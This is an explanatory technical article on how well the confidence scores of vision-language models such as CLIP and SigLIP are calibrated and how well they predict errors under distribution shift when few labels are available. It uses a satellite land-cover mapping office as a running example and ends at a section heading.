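# Calibrated uncertainty in vision-language models under distribution shift, with few labels

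## How a vision-language model scores an image, and what calibration means

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that learns from images and text together. Given an image and a list of possible labels in ordinary words, it can pick a label without any training on labelled examples of the task. This is called zero-shot classification. The model also gives each label a confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and it is *calibrated* if that number matches the chance that the label is right. Calibration is easy to check with thousands of labelled test images, but it becomes difficult when the images differ from those the model learned from and almost none of them are labelled.

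A regional mapping office might want to sort satellite images into ten types of land cover, such as forest, pasture, highway and industrial buildings. It has a few dozen tiles that a surveyor labelled by hand, but no training set. With a VLM, the office can type ten short texts, such as "a satellite photo of a forest", and have a classifier the same afternoon. A public benchmark gives a rough idea of how accurate it would be. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, sorted 27,000 small images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, covering cities in 34 countries, into ten such classes. They trained a conventional neural network on 80% of these images, and it classified 98.57% of the rest correctly. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP, the best-known VLM, gets 42.0% right using only the label texts. More than half of the office's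 map could therefore be wrong. The few dozen labelled tiles cannot show where the errors are, so the office must rely on the confidence that the model attaches to each tile.

### From label texts to a probability

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a text into an embedding of the same length. During training, the system compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. This gives a square grid of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and likewise for each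 text and the images.

Zero-shot classification reuses the multiple-choice question with the label texts in place of the captions. Write $z$ for the embedding of the image and $t_k$ for the embedding of the text for label $k$. The cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(z,t_k)=\frac{z\cdot t_k}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

CLIP multiplies it by a scale $s$, a single number that it learned in training along with the encoders. The product is the logit of label $k$. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, so that the $K$ listed labels share a total probability of one:

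$$p_k=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(z,t_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s\cos(z,t_j)\big)}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest $p_k$, and that value is the softmax confidence. Radford and colleagues capped $s$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Many papers, including *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), write the same rule but divide by $\tau=1/s$ instead of multiplying by $s$. The text embedding $t_k$ is often an average over several phrasings ("a photo of a big …", "a photo of a small …"). Radford and colleagues gained 3.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, by averaging over 80 phrasings instead of using one.

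An example with invented numbers shows how the scale works. Suppose the only three labels are pasture, annual crop and forest, and a tile's cosines with their texts are 0.26, 0.25 and 0.22. At a scale of 100 the logits are 26, 25 and 22, and the softmax returns 72%, 27% and 1%. A difference of 0.01 in cosine becomes a factor of 2.7 in probability. Removing annual crop from the list raises the confidence in pasture to 98%, while adding a fourth text that also scores 0.26 to the original three lowers it to 42%. The confidence changes even though the image doesn't, because the softmax compares the listed labels only with one another. For the same reason, it cannot return "none of these".

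SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind, drops the multiple choice. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained it on a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of image and text in the batch. The score passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

$$q_k=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s\cos(z,t_k)+b)\big)}$$

The bias $b$ is also learned. It starts at −10, and the scale at 10, because a batch of $n$ pairs contains $n$ matches and $n^2-n$ mismatches, so "no" is nearly always the right answer at first. The $q_k$ need not add up to one, so all of them can be close to zero for a picture that fits no label. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically put SigLIP's scores through a softmax over the listed labels, which loses this advantage. The bias is the same for every label, so it cancels and leaves CLIP's rule.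 SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds further training objectives. Its B/16 encoder reaches 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 68.3% for CLIP's encoder of the same size.

CLIP and SigLIP are contrastive VLMs. Generative VLMs usually connect an image encoder of this type to a large language model. They generate their answers word by word and need no list of labels, so their confidence has to come from the word probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, or a percentage that the model writes out.

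### Calibration

The usual definition is due to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let $\hat Y$ be the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat Y=Y \mid \hat P=p\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80 should be right. No finite test can verify this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, the expected calibration error is

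$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of right answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ the mean confidence there. Papers quote it either as a fraction or in percentage points.

Ten tiles are enough to work it through:

| Confidence | Tiles | Right | Accuracy in the bin | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
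| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.19. Mean confidence (0.71) exceeds overall accuracy (0.60) by only 0.11, because the model is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the other two, and these errors partly cancel in the averages. With all ten tiles in one bin, the ECE would also be 0.11. ECE therefore depends on the binning, and papers bin differently, so small differences between their ECE values mean little. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

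For CLIP on EuroSAT, Jiang and colleagues measured an ECE of 7.2 points. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so with 42.0% accuracy the mean confidence must lie between about 35% and 49%. The classifier is poor, but its mean confidence is fairly close to its accuracy. These averages don't identify which tiles' predictions to trust.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

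A model that assigns 80% confidence to every image and is right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero and satisfies the formal definition of calibration. But its confidence is useless for deciding which images a person should check again, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Identifying errors is a separate task, called error detection, that depends only on the order of the confidences.

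The common measure for it is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A tie counts as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The constant model scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The score for the ten tiles above is barely higher. Their six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 9 and lower confidence in 7, so the AUROC is 12.5/24, or 0.52.

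A model can also rank its answers well and be badly calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who read 0.98 as the probability of being right would be badly misled. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder version of this in ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their network's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 66%, yet the AUROC was 0.87. On handwritten digits, the wrong answers averaged 86% and the AUROC was 0.97. In these experiments, softmax confidence ranked answers quite well but was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was right. Whether the same holds for a VLM on unfamiliar images has to be tested, and even if it does, the office can't set the cut-off from a good ranking alone.

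Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over all images. In expectation, it is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. It splits into two parts, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls calibration error and refinement error. For the constant model, applied to the question "is this answer right?", the calibration error is zero and the refinement error is 0.50 (with natural logarithms). A model whose confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would have no refinement error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides refinement error further, into information about the image that the model's score discards and uncertainty that would remain even if every feature of the image were used. Recalibration, which maps each old confidence to a new one after training, can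 reduce only the calibration error, so recovering the discarded information requires a different score.

Log loss is also the usual training objective for classifiers, so their poor calibration seems surprising. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, which leaves it overconfident on new images.

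### Two sources of uncertainty

A Sentinel-2 tile in EuroSAT measures 64 by 64 pixels, at a resolution of up to ten metres per pixel. If a tile shows a river along the edge of a forest, both labels fit, and more training would not settle which one the annotator chose. Uncertainty that comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself is called aleatoric. Another tile may clearly show plastic greenhouses of a kind that hardly appeared in the training data. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned, and training on more images of such greenhouses could reduce it.

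The boundary depends on the model's input. Sentinel-2 records 13 spectral bands, several of them in the infrared, but CLIP receives an ordinary colour picture made from only three. Two crops that look identical in colour may well differ in the infrared, so some of the ambiguity comes from the office's choice of input rather than from the ground itself.

A confidence of 50% can arise in either way. The greenhouses call for more labelled examples, while the river calls for a better image or a looser label. CLIP's scoring rule does not distinguish the two cases. Its encoders map each input to a single fixed point, and Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* that such a mapping cannot express uncertainty about concepts introduced by a change of domain. They add that calibration methods cannot capture epistemic uncertainty either. A recalibrated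 50% may be right on average over all tiles without showing that the greenhouses are new.

### How the data can shift

Calibration is defined over a particular population of images and labels, so a model that is calibrated on ImageNet photographs, for example, may not be calibrated on another population. Distribution shift is a difference between the source, the data used to train or calibrate the model, and the target, the data on which the model will be used. Three kinds of shift matter here, and a real deployment often combines them.

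In covariate shift, the images change in appearance but the right label for any given image stays the same. Replacing photographs with sketches is a severe example. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECE values above 55% for uncalibrated models carried over from ImageNet to sketches of the same objects. CLIP's ECE on those sketches is 4.9%. The comparison is loose because the models and set-ups differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that CLIP learned from varied captioned images on the web, presumably including drawings. Sketches may therefore be a much smaller shift for CLIP than for a model trained on ImageNet photographs. Tu and colleagues remark that the line between familiar and unfamiliar classes also blurs for VLMs.

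Class frequencies may also change while the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose a model gives a tile a well-calibrated 80% probability of being pasture rather than crop, or odds of 4 to 1, in a region where the two are equally common. In a region where crops outnumber pastures nine to one, the odds for the same tile should be 4 to 9, or 31%. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a severe case in a small classifier that reads a video-language model's internal state and estimates whether the footage so far is enough to answer a question. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark with a different base rate. Accuracy on that benchmark was 14% at the old decision threshold and 87% at one chosen with target labels. The new threshold may simply have switched nearly every prediction from one class to the other, which would explain why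 the two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%.

The third change is in the list of labels. Users of a VLM can edit this list, for example by replacing "spider" with "black widow" or by going from ten classes to a thousand. The softmax is computed over all the labels in the list, so each edit changes the confidences even for the same pictures, as in the invented pasture tile example.

Researchers measure these effects on a few test sets, most of them variants of ImageNet. The table shows the percentages Jiang and colleagues reported for CLIP with its ViT-B/16 image encoder and no adaptation.

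| Test set | What it contains | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 object classes | 66.7 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 60.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes | 74.0 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes | 46.1 | 4.9 |
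| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered but hard pictures in 200 classes | 47.8 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage | – | – |
| EuroSAT | 27,000 satellite tiles in ten land-cover classes | 42.0 | 7.2 |

A few of these datasets need caution. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-V2, found that classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, apparently because its images are slightly harder. ImageNet-R appears easier for CLIP than ImageNet, probably because it has fewer labels to confuse. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), it was limited to 200 classes partly so that annotators would not have to make distinctions such as Norwich from Norfolk terriers in a drawing. For ImageNet-C, *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists 15 types of damage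 and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19, each at five strengths, so averages over "ImageNet-C" do not always cover the same images. EuroSAT has between 2,000 and 3,000 tiles per class, a balance that few real territories would match, so results on it provide little evidence about the effect of changed class frequencies.

### What scarce data means

The mapping office has plenty of images but few labels. Sentinel-2 sends down about 1.6 terabytes of compressed images a day. Helber and colleagues, who checked all 27,000 of their tiles by hand several times, call the lack of labels the main obstacle in the field. In medicine, labels have to come from specialists. Radford and colleagues list detecting tumours in lymph nodes among CLIP's weak spots and note that almost no human could do it without prior experience either.

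"Few" labels usually means a few dozen to a few hundred for the whole task. Baumann and colleagues, for example, adapted a model to EuroSAT with 200 labels, or twenty for each of its ten classes if the classes are balanced. Classes seldom are. If a type of land cover makes up 1% of a territory, a random sample of 50 tiles has about a 60% chance of containing none of it. If the same 50 tiles are divided evenly among ten confidence bins, each bin holds five, and a single wrong answer changes that bin's measured accuracy by 20 points.

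## What a similarity score says about the chance of error

Baumann and colleagues distrust similarity scores because CLIP maps each image to a single fixed point. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) add that a wrong label can also score high, and conclude that neither the cosine nor the softmax computed from it is a reliable measure of confidence. The criticisms of similarity scores concern how an encoder represents an image, where image and text embeddings lie, and what the softmax does with the cosines. All of these observations are correct, but they are much stronger evidence against the raw cosine than against softmax confidence.

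### One point per image

An embedding has no entry for the number of similar images in the training data. An encoder trained on thousands of pictures of plastic greenhouses and another trained on none could map the office's greenhouse tile to the same point, and every score computed from that point would then be the same. Even if the embedding's length varied with familiarity, the score would not reflect it, because the cosine formula divides by that length.

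A low score may be a good warning of error even if it cannot separate new tiles from ambiguous ones. An unfamiliar tile may well be about equally far from several label texts, which lowers the softmax confidence just as ambiguity does. Ordinary image classifiers are just as deterministic, yet in *ShiftGuard* (2026) the softmax confidence of a ten-class network separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.923. Distance in the network's feature space, a more direct measure of how unusual an image is, reached only 0.822. Adding that distance to a combination of confidence and entropy (a measure of how evenly the labels share the probability) lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. These results come from a single run on a network that got 92.4% of a sample right, so they are weak evidence about VLMs on satellite images, but they do show that a deterministic score can help predict errors.

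### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings share a space but occupy separate regions of it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this separation the modality gap. They took 5,000 photographs with captions and compared the embeddings within each group. Two photographs had an average cosine of 0.47 and two captions 0.51, although most of these pairs had nothing to do with each other. If the embeddings pointed equally in all directions, both averages would be close to zero. Each encoder instead uses a narrow cone of directions, and the two cones point different ways. Their centres lie 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1. Since the squared length of a cone's centre is roughly the average cosine within it, a random photograph and a random caption must have an average cosine of about

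$$\frac{0.47+0.51-0.82^2}{2}\approx 0.15$$

Two unrelated photographs have much more similar embeddings than a photograph and a typical caption do. Matching image-caption pairs score higher than mismatched ones, but *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that their cosines are still far from 1. A cosine of 0.28 can be an excellent match and does not mean a probability of 28%.

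Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. A network with random weights confines its outputs to a narrow cone. Two embeddings from an untrained ResNet, a common image network, have an average cosine of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start with different cones, and contrastive training preserves the separation. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) disputes this account, because a gap also developed when training started without one. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several other explanations, and the cause remains unsettled.

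Lin and colleagues suspect that the gap drowns out the information about uncertainty in an image-text distance. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, provide a way to check this. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, they found that a single direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres. Splitting every embedding along that direction breaks a cosine into four parts, here in simplified notation:

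$$\cos(z,t_k)=a+c(z)+b_k+m_k(z)$$

The constant $a$ is the same for every image and label. The term $c(z)$ depends only on the image, and $b_k$ only on the label text. These two terms arise because some images and texts lie further along the gap than the average image or text. The term $m_k(z)$ contains everything else, including how well the image's content matches the label.

The constant $a$ does not change a ranking, because adding the same amount to every cosine preserves their order, so low cosines are not a problem in themselves. The term $c(z)$ distorts a ranking by raw cosine because it raises or lowers all of an image's cosines together. One tile can have a higher top score than another simply because it lies closer to texts in general. The softmax removes both $a$ and $c(z)$, since they are the same for all labels.

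The label term $b_k$ remains after the softmax and favours the same labels in every picture. Sharma and Saxena removed it by subtracting the average image's position along the gap from every image embedding. This changed 27% of the predictions of their CLIP and SigLIP encoders. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of all answers went from right to wrong and only 5.8% from wrong to right. The gap's label preferences are therefore partly useful, but other preferences reduce accuracy. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimated CLIP's overall preference for each label from its predictions on unlabelled images. Correcting for this preference raised average accuracy over ten datasets from 64.6% to 68.4%.

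Simply closing the modality gap does not solve the problem. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the centres of the image and text embeddings steadily closer on ten classification datasets, and accuracy eventually fell. Moving the centres changes the score differences between labels unevenly, so predictions can concentrate on a few classes.

### What the softmax keeps

With a scale of 100 and two labels, an image with cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 gets a softmax confidence of 95%. A second image with cosines of 0.18 and 0.15 also gets 95%, although it matches both texts much less well. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* that adding any amount to all of an image's logits leaves the softmax unchanged. They call the highest cosine the level of a match, and its lead over the average label's cosine the sharpness. Softmax confidence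 doesn't depend on the level. At CLIP's scale, it depends mostly on the labels with cosines closest to the highest. A third label at 0.27 cuts the first image's confidence from 95% to about 70%, while a third label at 0.20 leaves it at 95%.

Ignoring the level is most dangerous when the true label is not on the list. Suppose the second image shows a solar farm, and the list contains only pasture (0.18) and highway (0.15). The model predicts "pasture" with 95% confidence. If the list had included a text for solar farms that scored 0.27, the confidence in pasture would have been 0.01%.

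Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested how well CLIP's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They ran CLIP twice on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. With all 1,000 labels on the list, CLIP got 31,023 pictures right. For the second run they deleted each picture's true label, so all 50,000 answers had to be wrong. The AUROC for separating the right answers in the first run from the errors in the second was 0.797 for softmax confidence and 0.722 for the raw cosine. A softmax cut-off that keeps 95% of the right answers also accepts about 69% of the pictures whose label is missing. SigLIP's AUROC was only 0.810, although its yes-or-no training could in principle let it reject all the labels for such a picture.

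This is a hard test because a label similar to the deleted one often remains among the other 999. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) used out-of-distribution images that had little in common with the labels. When the labels were car models and these images showed wildlife, scenery and textures, a softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.999. With 100 varied ImageNet classes as labels, it reached 0.945. They used a scale of 1 instead of CLIP's 100, so the score depends on the top label's lead over the average label, not just over its closest rivals. They also prove that such a score accepts no more out-of-distribution images than the raw cosine does, if the scale is low enough and those images match all labels except the best match about equally well.

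The softmax score is not always the best at detecting images whose class is not on the list. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven scores on seventeen datasets, each time with a cut-off that keeps 95% of the images whose class is listed. On photographs of 200 bird species, the highest raw cosine let through 2% of the unlisted images, while Ming and colleagues' softmax score let through 23%. In such a narrow domain, a poor match with every label is a clear sign that an image does not belong. On EuroSAT, tiles match no label text sharply even when their class is listed, and the softmax score did little better than chance. Every one of the seven scores let through more than 80% of the unlisted images on at least one dataset.

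A longer list does not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues found that misclassifications increased as they added labels, since an image whose correct label was already on the list can be matched to a new one instead. The choice of words matters too. Lin and colleagues replaced ImageNet's 1,000 labels with 548 broader names from WordNet, a database of English words, and then with 299 even broader ones. Although the images were the same and the lists were shorter, accuracy fell to 32.5% and then 19.2%, and the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 0.718 and then 0.679.

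### Crowded embeddings in damaged images

Noise or blur can destroy information before the model compares an image with the label texts. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) measured how widely CLIP's image embeddings spread on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 15 types of artificial damage at five strengths. As the damage grew stronger, the embeddings became more alike, both within and between classes. Across the 75 damaged versions and the clean one, the spread between the class averages had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

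They explain this with a simplified model of two equally common classes. Because every embedding has the same length, whatever the damage adds must take its share from something else. Let $C$ be the squared size of the features that identify the class, $I$ that of all other content, and $D$ that of the features that damage of strength 1 introduces. At strength $v$, the spread between the classes is

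$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{C}{C+I+v^2D}$$

If the class features make up a quarter of the total in a clean image ($C=1$, $I=3$), damage with $v^2D=4$ cuts the spread from 1/4 to 1/8. The class features are still there, but they affect every cosine less.

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) reports the same crowding in seven contrastive VLMs, including SigLIP. For CLIP on a ten-class version of the dataset, heavy random noise raised the average cosine similarity between pictures from 0.79 to 0.92, while weather effects and most kinds of blur raised it only to between 0.82 and 0.85. Across the 15 types of damage, the correlation between crowding and loss of accuracy was 0.91. Better label texts do not seem to help, since *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that describing the damage in the text does not restore CLIP's accuracy.

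Kang and Guo also prove that extreme crowding pushes all images towards the label whose text lies closest to the crowd. Their proof requires that label's lead over the others to be more than twice the distance of any image from the crowd's centre. An average cosine of 0.92 puts a typical image about 0.29 from the centre, so the lead would have to exceed 0.57, or 57 logits at a scale of 100. CLIP is far from that point, since it still gets about 45% of the noisy pictures right, and giving them all the same label would get only 10% right with ten balanced classes. A milder form of the effect is plausible, because as the class features shrink, the content terms $m_k(z)$ differ less between labels and the fixed preferences $b_k$ determine more of the answers.

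The office could compute the average cosine between its own tiles without labels, but the result would be difficult to interpret. The average for undamaged images was 0.47 in Liang and colleagues' set of captioned photographs and 0.79 in Kang and Guo's test. A high value for the office's tiles might mean only that they all show countryside from above. The average would be more useful for comparing two batches of the same kind of tile, such as those from before and after a change of sensor.

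### How well the two scores detect errors

Lin and colleagues tested the raw cosine and softmax confidence as baselines for their own method. Unlike in the tests with intruders, the true label was always on the list, so the only question was whether CLIP had picked it. The table gives their results for CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, raw cosine | AUROC, softmax confidence |
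|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects in 1,000 classes | 62.0 | 0.658 | 0.807 |
| Flowers-102 | Flowers in 102 classes | 63.8 | 0.727 | 0.863 |
| Food-101 | Dishes in 101 classes | 81.2 | 0.746 | 0.871 |
| DTD | Textures in 47 classes | 42.9 | 0.662 | 0.770 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite tiles in ten classes | 36.0 | 0.457 | 0.633 |

They also report these baselines for the more accurate ViT-B/16 encoder, but the numbers for ImageNet, Flowers-102 and Food-101 are identical to SigLIP's, probably because of a copying error.

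Softmax confidence beats the raw cosine on all five datasets, by 11 to 18 points of AUROC. On EuroSAT, the raw cosine is worse than chance, so wrong answers tend to have slightly higher cosines than right ones. This could happen if the text for one class matches satellite images in general, because the model would then give that label to tiles from other classes, with high cosines.

These results are a serious objection to the view that similarity scores carry little information. The AUROC of 0.81 on ImageNet is well above chance, and the confidence score behind it requires only cosine similarities and a softmax. The signal can also persist when the images change. With ViT-B/16, Lin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 for softmax confidence on ImageNet-V2 and 0.815 on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Crowding evidently doesn't have to ruin the ranking, perhaps because when an image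 loses its class features, its top label also loses its clear lead over the others, which lowers the confidence.

The best evidence for the objection comes from ImageNet-A, whose pictures are unaltered but hard. Softmax confidence scored 0.761 there, higher than the methods meant to replace it. The two versions of Lin and colleagues' method, which compares a new image with stored training images of the predicted class, scored 0.703 and 0.688. TrustVLM, an earlier method that also uses stored images, scored 0.643. All three had done better than softmax confidence on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C. Their stored images came from ordinary ImageNet, and comparing such different pictures with them apparently worked poorly.

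For the mapping office, the EuroSAT row matters more. Suppose the office sets a cut-off on softmax confidence that keeps 95% of the right answers. According to Lin and colleagues' figures, it would also keep 88% of the wrong answers, and accuracy among the accepted tiles would rise only from 36.0% to 37.8%. The same procedure on ImageNet keeps 71% of the wrong answers and raises accuracy from 62.0% to 68.5%. In both cases, a stricter cut-off would remove more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

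When the true label is among the candidates, raw cosine similarity is a poor predictor of whether the model has chosen it. Softmax confidence has some predictive value, but how much depends on the shift, the candidate labels and the encoder. On EuroSAT, replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.633 to 0.762, although accuracy rose by only six points.

The office cannot tell from the scores which of these situations it is in, because the scores depend only on the images and the label texts. If the office decided that temporary grassland counts as annual crop, some right answers would become wrong, but every confidence on the map would stay the same. To tell the situations apart, the office needs tiles with known labels, and it has only a few dozen.

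## Checking calibration on new data with few labels

Suppose the mapping office finds that when the model labels EuroSAT tiles with 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. For that to hold in the office's own territory, the chance of a right answer at each level of confidence has to be the same on the target ($T$) as on the source ($S$):

$$\mathbb{P}_T\big(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p\big)=\mathbb{P}_S\big(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p\big)$$

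EuroSAT's labels can establish only the right-hand side. The left-hand side may differ even if the correct label of every possible tile stays the same. For example, suppose half of the EuroSAT tiles with 80% confidence show valleys, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half show mountains, where it is right 70% of the time. If nine in ten tiles with that confidence in the office's territory show mountains, only 72% of the answers there are right. Adjusting the model on source data may not help. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives an example in which this adjustment made the model's calibration on the target worse.

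### Same images, different labels

The office has plenty of unlabelled tiles, which would show that mountains are more common but not what the correct labels are. Suppose a northern and a southern office receive the same 1,000 tiles, all of which the model labels as pasture. The northern office counts temporary grassland as pasture, so 800 of the model's answers are right. The southern office counts it as annual crop, so only 500 are right. A method that uses no labels from either office must give both the same confidences. If it returns 80%, it is calibrated in the north and 30 points too high in the south. If it returns 65%, it is 15 points too low in the north and 15 points too high in the south.

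No label-free method can escape this. Let $m$ be the mean confidence, and $a$ and $b$ the accuracies in the two places. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}_a+\mathrm{ECE}_b\;\ge\;|m-a|+|m-b|\;\ge\;|a-b|$$

At least one of the two offices therefore has an ECE of half the difference in accuracy or more, here 15 points.

Even when the definition of a label stays fixed, labelled source data and unlabelled target images may not determine a classifier's error rate on the target. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes whose images follow overlapping bell curves. On the target, more images fall under one of the curves. That class could have become more common, or the mix of images could have changed while the label probabilities for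 each image stayed the same. Both explanations fit the data perfectly but imply different error rates. Garg and colleagues prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out from such data only if assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the probability of each label given the image.

They also propose a way to estimate target accuracy without labels. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target images above that threshold as the estimate. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on benchmark shifts that included damaged images and new photographs of familiar classes. This is good evidence that many benchmark shifts resemble one another, but the northern and southern offices would still get the same estimate.

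### Assumptions that make source labels useful

Under covariate shift, source labels can stand in for target labels if each one counts in proportion to how much more common its image is on the target:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

In the mountain example, valley tiles make up half of the source group and a tenth of the target group, so each valley tile gets a weight of 0.2 and each mountain tile gets 1.8. The weighted accuracy is $(0.2\times 90\%+1.8\times 70\%)/2 = 72\%$, which is correct.

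Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 100 source labels with these weights are equivalent to about 61 unweighted ones. The office would also have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell source tiles from target tiles. The method also works only for kinds of images that occur in the source. If EuroSAT contained no plastic greenhouses, weighting could not correct for their absence.

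The alternative is to assume that only the class frequencies have changed. For example, a chest X-ray model might be calibrated at a hospital where half of the patients have pneumonia, and give a 90% probability of pneumonia to 9% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without it. Among 10,000 patients, that is 450 with pneumonia and 50 without, so 90% is correct. A screening programme then uses the model on a population in which 5% have pneumonia. Among 10,000 people, 45 with the disease and 95 without it get the same score, so the true probability is 45/140, or 32%.

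With source frequencies $\pi_k$ and target frequencies $q_k$, the general correction is

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k\,q_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j/\pi_j}$$

If the shift had been a covariate shift, the 90% would have been right without correction. So the same X-ray gets 90% or 32% depending on which kind of shift we assume.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) studied changes in class frequency in 30 medical classification tasks. Ignoring these changes can lead to miscalibrated probabilities, badly placed decision thresholds and misleading test results. Its proposed remedy needs an estimate of the new frequencies but no new labelled images. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) similarly reweight labelled source data to estimate the calibration error.

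The new frequencies might come from health statistics or a land survey. Expectation-maximisation can also estimate them from unlabelled images. It corrects every image's probabilities using a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), which tests this procedure, notes that such a correction also needs the source frequencies. This is a problem for zero-shot classification, because CLIP never had a training set for the task and so has no $\pi_k$ to divide by.

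The office can't rely on either assumption. A drier region will probably have both different-looking pastures and fewer of them.

### Does calibration carry over in practice?

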